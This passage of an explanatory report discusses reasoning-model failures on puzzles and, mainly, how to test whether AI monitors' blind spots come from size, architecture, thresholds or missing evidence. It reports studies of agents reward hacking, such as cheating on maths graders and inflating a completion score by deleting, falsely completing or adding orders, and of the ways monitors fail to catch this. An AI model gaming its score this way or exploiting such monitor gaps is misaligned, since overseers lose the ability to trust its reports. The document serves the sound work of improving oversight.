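Models that reason at length before answering can also fail for reasons that have little to do with their size or architecture. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested such models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

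Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy dropped to almost zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

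Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the experiment's design. Listing all the moves for a large tower risked exceeding the models' output limits, and some models said in their answers that they were stopping for this reason. The automatic grading could not distinguish a decision to stop from a mistake. The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat also had no solution, but the models received a zero for not finding one. Instead of asking for the full list of moves, Lawsen proposed asking for a short program that prints it.

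In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They maintained that output limits could not explain the remaining failures. The eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, but the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40. On River Crossing, the models mostly failed with only three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. The researchers excluded programs and other tools to measure the models' own reasoning.

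An independent replication partly supported both sides. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with a new prompt for each stage. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs.

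The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the boat held four people. When the boat held only three, the model had much more trouble with four or five pairs. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, notes that Shojaee and colleagues use "complexity" to mean the number of objects in a puzzle. In River Crossing, more objects do not necessarily make a puzzle harder.

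A small error rate per move could also produce the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each move right with the same probability, its chance of completing the puzzle falls quickly as the number of moves grows.

| Disks | Moves | Solved with 1% errors per move | Solved with 0.1% errors per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

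*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports evidence for this kind of explanation. Its version of the puzzle has ten disks labelled in random order, so that models cannot recite a memorised solution. The prompt gives an exact rule for choosing each move and requests only the first part of the solution. As the number of requested moves increased, accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate.

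However, a constant error rate does not fit all of the original results. A model that makes its first mistake after about 40 moves on average would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. Its error rate per move must therefore have been higher with eight disks than with five. DeepSeek-R1 also failed when the researchers removed the randomness from its choice of words, although that does not rule out errors in the underlying computation.

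None of these experiments changed a model's size while holding the rest fixed, or compared architectures trained on the same text. They are evidence about particular systems from 2025. Even a complete failure on ten disks would not establish an architectural limit, because an output limit or a slow build-up of errors would produce the same scores.

### One pass or a whole system

Scaffolding can combine unreliable steps into a reliable system. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that completed a task of more than a million steps, about as many as the Tower of Hanoi requires with 20 disks. A single model would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of doing this. According to the paper, leading models on their own become unreliable after five or six disks. MAKER's success came from the combination of many model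 calls and the procedure that organises them.

How the scaffolding divides the task can also affect what success shows. In one of the methods that *LEAD* (2026) compares, the model receives only the rules, the solution strategy and the current position, and returns one move and the new position. Its earlier reasoning is left out of the input, so a confused passage from 50 moves ago cannot mislead it. The surrounding program runs the game from one move to the next. Success would show that the model can carry out one step reliably, not that it can keep track of a long sequence without help.

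Written reasoning works in a similar way, except that the model organises the steps itself. A model with 36 layers that writes 500 tokens before its verdict can use up to 18,000 layers in sequence, so the company can't tell from a correct verdict whether 36 layers would have been enough.

Tools can replace the missing ability completely. A model that writes a correct ten-line program for the Tower of Hanoi shows that it knows the procedure, but the computer makes the 1,023 moves. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) applies the same idea to recurrent models, whose fixed-size memory prevents them from recalling arbitrary details of a long text. The researchers trained Mamba and other recurrent models to use an external memory or a search command that lists every place where a word occurs. On a task that required following a network of logical operations, models with the search command handled networks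 of 1,000 points, far larger than those in their training. The models' own memory was still limited, but the search command meant that the task no longer depended on it.

The right test therefore depends on how the company will use the monitor. If the monitor will always have time to reason and a tool that looks up the latest status of each permission, the relevant test is of the complete system, and a limit on what the model can answer immediately may not matter. But success with 500 tokens of reasoning is no evidence that the monitor can judge millions of actions without writing anything, or that a model four times as large could.

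## How would these designs test a monitor's blind spot?

Larger monitors usually catch more misconduct, although the improvement can level off. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi et al., 2025) used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. These monitors read written solutions from eight models trained to cheat on mathematics problems and judged whether each solution was honest. Four of the eight could copy the correct answer, which the prompt disguised as a problem number, and four could exploit a grader that accepted any negative number.

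Larger monitors did better on all eight models, but the monitor with 72 billion parameters did little better than the one with 14 billion. Cheating by more capable models was harder to catch because their reasoning looked more convincing. The comparison is within one model family, so it resembles the company's situation. Its weakness is the score, F1, which combines the share of cheating caught with the share of flags that were correct. The monitors had no common threshold for flagging. If half the solutions were dishonest, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.67, so part of the improvement could come from differences in how readily the monitors flagged solutions.

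*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) counted false alarms separately. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of listed orders that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without doing the work. The monitors had to distinguish cheating from honest mistakes. One monitor prompt named the two forbidden actions, and the other defined manipulation by its effect on the visible score. The AUC column shows how often a cheating attempt got a higher suspicion score than an honest failure with an inflated visible score.

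| Monitor | Prompt | Cheating caught | Honest failures flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Named actions | 2 of 14 | 4 of 35 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3B | Effect on score | 0 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B | Named actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B | Effect on score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Named actions | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |

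Changing the prompt mostly changed how suspicious the 8-billion-parameter monitor was, while Gemini was better at telling cheating from failure. But with only 14 attempts, the 95 percent interval for the AUC of 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.93. The models also differ in training data and architecture, so size may not explain why Gemini did better.

A third way to cheat reversed the ranking. The agent added extra orders to the list and completed them, which raised the completed share. Neither prompt mentioned this trick. Gemini flagged none of 25 such cases, although its explanations usually mentioned the extra work. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, given the full log, flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar but honest cases. But every explanation it gave wrongly described the agent as having removed required orders. On a scaling curve, this would look like a blind spot that gets worse with capability,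 even though the smaller model flagged every case for the wrong reason. The company should therefore read a sample of its monitors' explanations before it interprets a curve.

### Shared errors

A monitor from a different company may have the same blind spot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. In a second set of 349 models, agreement was higher for pairs with the same developer or base architecture, and for pairs of more accurate models even when they shared neither.

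Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two monitors each miss 40 percent of violations. If their errors were independent, both would catch 36 percent and both would miss 16 percent, so they would agree on 52 percent. If both instead miss the same 32 percent, they agree on 84 percent and κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.67. Goel and colleagues' version of κ also uses the models' probabilities. Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, and using a different architecture, such as Mamba, did not seem enough to make the errors more diverse.

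Such overlap limits what a company can gain by having several monitors vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent.

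Models can make the same errors for reasons outside the network. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors among 15 models that estimated quantities. It lists similar training text, the construction of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible reasons. If a transformer monitor and a hybrid monitor miss the same logs, those explanations become more likely than a limit specific to one architecture.

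### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

Any monitor can catch every violation by flagging every log. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 monitors and found that those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). Using the same threshold for every monitor does not make them comparable. In *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), six models rated the probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100. With a threshold of 50, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2 percent of the honest responses and GPT-5 Nano 35.3 percent.

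The company should instead give each monitor its own threshold, chosen so that all of them flag the same share of clean logs, and then compare how many violations they catch. If the suspicion scores for clean logs and violations follow two bell curves of equal width, the detection rate is:

detection = Φ(d − z)

d is the distance between the averages of the two curves, and z is the distance from the clean average to the threshold, both in standard deviations. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The table shows one monitor with d = 2 at different thresholds.

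| Clean logs flagged | Violations caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 76% |

If the company measured its small monitor at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and its large one at 10 percent, the large one would appear to catch twice as many violations even if the two were equally good. The right rate depends on how many alarms the company's staff can review. When one log in 1,000 contains a violation, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces about ten false alarms for every violation, whether or not the monitor catches it.

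The clean logs should include failed jobs and honest mistakes. If they contain only smooth, successful work, a monitor can do well by flagging anything that went wrong.

### The right transcripts

All the monitors should read the same saved transcripts. If the company tests its old monitor on last year's agent and a larger one on this year's, the new agent may be harder to read, which would hide an improvement in the monitor. The company can measure the effects of changing the monitor and changing the agent by saving transcripts from two agents and having every monitor read both sets.

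The input format should also stay the same, because a change can help one model and harm another. When Quan and colleagues removed the written thinking from the input, Qwen3.5-4B's AUC rose from 0.779 to 0.849, while the stronger Qwen Flash's AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.950.

The company will probably have to plant most of its violations, since natural ones are rare. Planted errors are often easier to find. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models check descriptions of computer hardware for bugs. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6 percent) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8 percent). Mahmud suggests this is because a planted bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one sits in code written to look right. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), checks by a language model stopped 70 to 90 percent of planted database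 errors, but the full system stopped only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers that a model had produced itself. The 70 to 90 percent figure is somewhat inflated, because the system also stopped more than a third of the unaltered answers.

The company should therefore report planted and natural violations separately. With 50 natural cases and a detection rate near 50 percent, the standard error is 7 percentage points. That estimate is too imprecise to measure a trend across sizes, but precise enough to show whether the planted cases are much too easy.

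Wrong labels can make a monitor appear to have a blind spot when it has none. In Mahmud's first data set, most models seemed to miss 30 to 50 percent of the bugs from one code generator. All of these misses came from three modules that were logically correct but had failed their tests because of how the simulator handled timing.

Some violations also leave no trace in the transcript. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives an upper limit for any monitor that reads a single transcript:

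balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations flagged and the share of clean transcripts passed. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if violations and clean cases produce the same distribution of transcripts and 1 if a perfect reader could always tell them apart. Suppose another system records the revocations, and only 30 percent of them appear in the logs. If the other violations look exactly like clean logs, TV is 0.3 and no monitor can exceed 65 percent balanced accuracy. To raise that limit, the company would have to give the monitor the missing records, because neither more parameters nor a different architecture would help.

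Even when the evidence is present, monitors of very different strength can miss it. In Xu's experiment, an assistant gave a customer a personal detail that sometimes belonged to someone else. In the easiest version, the leaked detail was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but nine language models averaged 60.9 percent balanced accuracy. Xu found no relation between the models' accuracy and their general capability, though nine models are enough to reveal only a strong relation. Adding one sentence asking whether the detail was of the right kind raised the average of seven models from 58.9 to 83.8 percent. A company that had tested only larger monitors could have mistaken the original failure for an architectural limit.

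### A hypothetical test with four monitors

Suppose the company tests its monitors with 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters on three types of violation:

- **Revoked permission:** the agent uses a permission that an earlier entry revoked by name.
- **Exchanged roles:** the agent acts in a role that an employee no longer holds after 20 exchanges of roles.
- **Rare rule:** the agent breaks a company rule that few training logs mention.

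These categories depend on the content of the logs. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) instead groups the misses of Qwen3 monitors by the monitor's reasoning. In one group, for example, the monitor judges each step in isolation and overlooks the overall pattern. These groups can suggest which types to test, but they cannot give a miss rate.

The company plants 1,000 violations of each type and makes a matching clean log for each. It also collects 10,000 ordinary clean logs to set the thresholds for a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If a monitor catches a share p of n violations, the standard error of its detection rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 violations and a detection rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points.

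Estimating the threshold from clean logs also adds error to the detection rate. With 1,000 clean logs, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means only ten false alarms, and its standard error is 0.3 points. Near 50 percent detection, each extra point of false alarms raises the detection rate by about 15 points, so uncertainty in the threshold adds 4.7 points of error, three times as much as the sampling of violations. With 10,000 clean logs, it adds 1.5 points.

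To measure the effect of size, the company fits a line to the detection rates, counting each fourfold increase in parameters as one step. The four sizes are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps, so the slope has a standard error of s/√5, where s is the standard error of one monitor's detection rate. The true slope must be about 2.8 times its standard error for the company to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent significance level.

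| Sources of error | Error for one monitor | Smallest detectable slope per fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 violations | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |
| The same, with the threshold from 1,000 clean logs | 5.0 points | 6.2 points |
| The same, with the threshold from 10,000 clean logs | 2.2 points | 2.7 points |
| The third row, plus a spread of 3 points between training runs | 3.7 points | 4.6 points |

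The monitors all read the same logs, so a log that is hard for every monitor lowers all four results and barely affects the slope. Correlated errors therefore make the size comparison more precise, although they make a vote less useful. If the errors correlate at 0.67, the smallest detectable slope in the first row falls from 2.0 to 1.1 points.

Differences between training runs are harder to overcome. With a spread of 3 points between runs, the smallest detectable slope would be 3.8 points even with unlimited logs. The company can estimate the spread by training several 1-billion-parameter monitors with different seeds, although larger monitors may vary more or less. Testing three types also increases the chance of a false discovery. Dividing the 5 percent significance level by three corrects for this, but it raises the smallest detectable slope in the third row from 2.7 to 3.1 points.

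Suppose the monitors catch the following shares. The ± figures are 95 percent margins that include the threshold error but not the spread between training runs.

| Type | 1 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion | 64 billion | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked permission | 12% | 14% | 13% | 15% | 0.8 ± 1.2 |
| Exchanged roles | 4% | 4% | 5% | 4% | 0.1 ± 0.6 |
| Rare rule | 9% | 19% | 31% | 44% | 11.7 ± 1.5 |

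If these trends continue, a 256-billion-parameter monitor would catch more than half of the rare-rule violations. It would improve detection of revoked permissions by at most about 2 points and of exchanged roles by less than 1. The first two curves look alike, so the company needs other tests to tell whether they have the same cause.

### Tests from cheap to costly

Training the 256-billion-parameter monitor on 20 tokens per parameter would take 7.9 × 10^24 FLOPs. If the logs average 10,000 tokens, running all four existing monitors on all 16,000 logs would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOPs. The table gives the approximate compute for each test as a share of the compute needed to train the larger monitor.

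| Test | What the company does | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and margin | Saves every monitor's scores and matches the false-alarm rates | 0.0003% |
| Probe | Trains a linear probe on internal states saved during the same run | Almost nothing extra |
| Prompt | Repeats the test with new wording or written reasoning | 0.0003% or more per prompt |
| Small fine-tune | Trains on 50 logs of one type and tests on all three | About 0.0003% per attempt |
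| Size ladder | Trains 1- and 4-billion-parameter monitors with the usual number of examples and with ten times as many, using three seeds each | 0.16% |
| Second architecture | Repeats those 12 runs with a hybrid | 0.16%, plus tuning |

Before starting, the company can run each monitor several times on the same logs to check whether its misses are systematic. Mahmud sampled five answers per item from three models, and all five answers agreed on 93 to 94 percent of the items. A majority vote did not improve accuracy.

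Results on the prompt test depend on whether the model gives its verdict or its reason first. Mahmud's reviewers originally gave the verdict first. Asking three of the weaker models for the reason first raised their accuracy by 8 points on average. Adding an instruction to trace the logic step by step increased the gain to between 11 and 16 points. The same instruction did not help when the verdict came first, because the models rarely changed a verdict they had already written.

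The company should test the fine-tuned monitor on all three types, since training it to detect one can make it worse at detecting another. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate on that type fell from 59 percent to zero, but it missed 86 percent of the programs that gamed their evaluation. Even after training on all of their 153,581 examples, the model still missed 70 percent of one category of evaluation gaming, compared with 49 percent before any fine-tuning.

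The last two tests require new training runs, but together they take about 0.3 percent of the compute for the larger monitor. The company can skip them for any type that a test using less compute has already fixed. If it compares architectures, it should do so at equal overall loss.

Suppose fine-tuning the 16-billion-parameter monitor on 50 logs raises its detection of revoked permissions from 13 to 71 percent, and the fine-tuned monitor detects 64 percent in differently worded logs about building access. The company should then look at its prompt and training labels before paying for a larger model.

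Suppose fine-tuning and extra examples don't help the monitors catch violations involving exchanged roles. Suppose also that the monitors catch 62 percent of these violations after three exchanges but 4 percent after 20, while a hybrid with the same overall loss catches 58 percent after 20. These results would point to a limit on state tracking in the transformers. Testing a deeper or looped transformer could show whether more layers would remove that limit.

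Suppose ten times as many examples of the rare rule raise the 4-billion-parameter monitor's score from 19 to 45 percent, about the same as the 64-billion-parameter monitor's. Then either more parameters or more examples would improve performance on that rule.

### Patterns of results

The table lists the most likely cause of each pattern, assuming that the labels are correct and several seeds agree.

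| Pattern | Most likely cause | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Detection is low at the monitor's usual threshold but good at the matched false-alarm rate | Misplaced threshold | Whether a larger monitor would have the same bias |
| The margin ranks the logs poorly, but a probe ranks them well | The monitor computes the verdict but does not express it | Whether size would help if the training labels stay the same |
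| A small fine-tune works on new kinds of log, but not for a control model without the ability | Unused ability | Whether a larger monitor would use it without fine-tuning |
| Ten times the examples fix both small monitors | Too few examples | How large a monitor would have to be to succeed without them |
| Ten times the examples fix only the 4-billion-parameter monitor | The smaller one has too few parameters for such a rare task | Whether still more examples would fix it too |
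| Detection rises with size, and extra examples do not help | Parametric limit | Whether width or depth matters, and how far the trend continues |
| Every transformer fails after many updates, but a hybrid with equal loss succeeds | Architectural limit at the depths tested | Whether more layers would be enough |
| The monitors catch planted violations but miss natural ones | The planted cases are easier or contain a clue | The cause of the natural misses |
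| Every size and both architectures fail, with or without extra examples | None stands out | Whether the evidence, the examples or a suitable design is missing |

A flat curve is also ambiguous when both the probe and the fine-tune fail, because both methods can miss an ability the model has. If the second, hybrid architecture succeeds, that reduces the ambiguity only if its training was no better.

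When everything fails, the company can have a person or a short program look for the violations using only the text the monitors received. If neither finds them, the logs probably lack the necessary evidence. If a program succeeds, as in Xu's experiment, the evidence is there, and the company can use the program to catch that type of violation while it looks for the cause. Kezendirane's simple two-rule check caught all 14 cheating attempts, with one false alarm among 35 honest failures. It caught none of the cases with extra orders, because nobody had written a rule for them.
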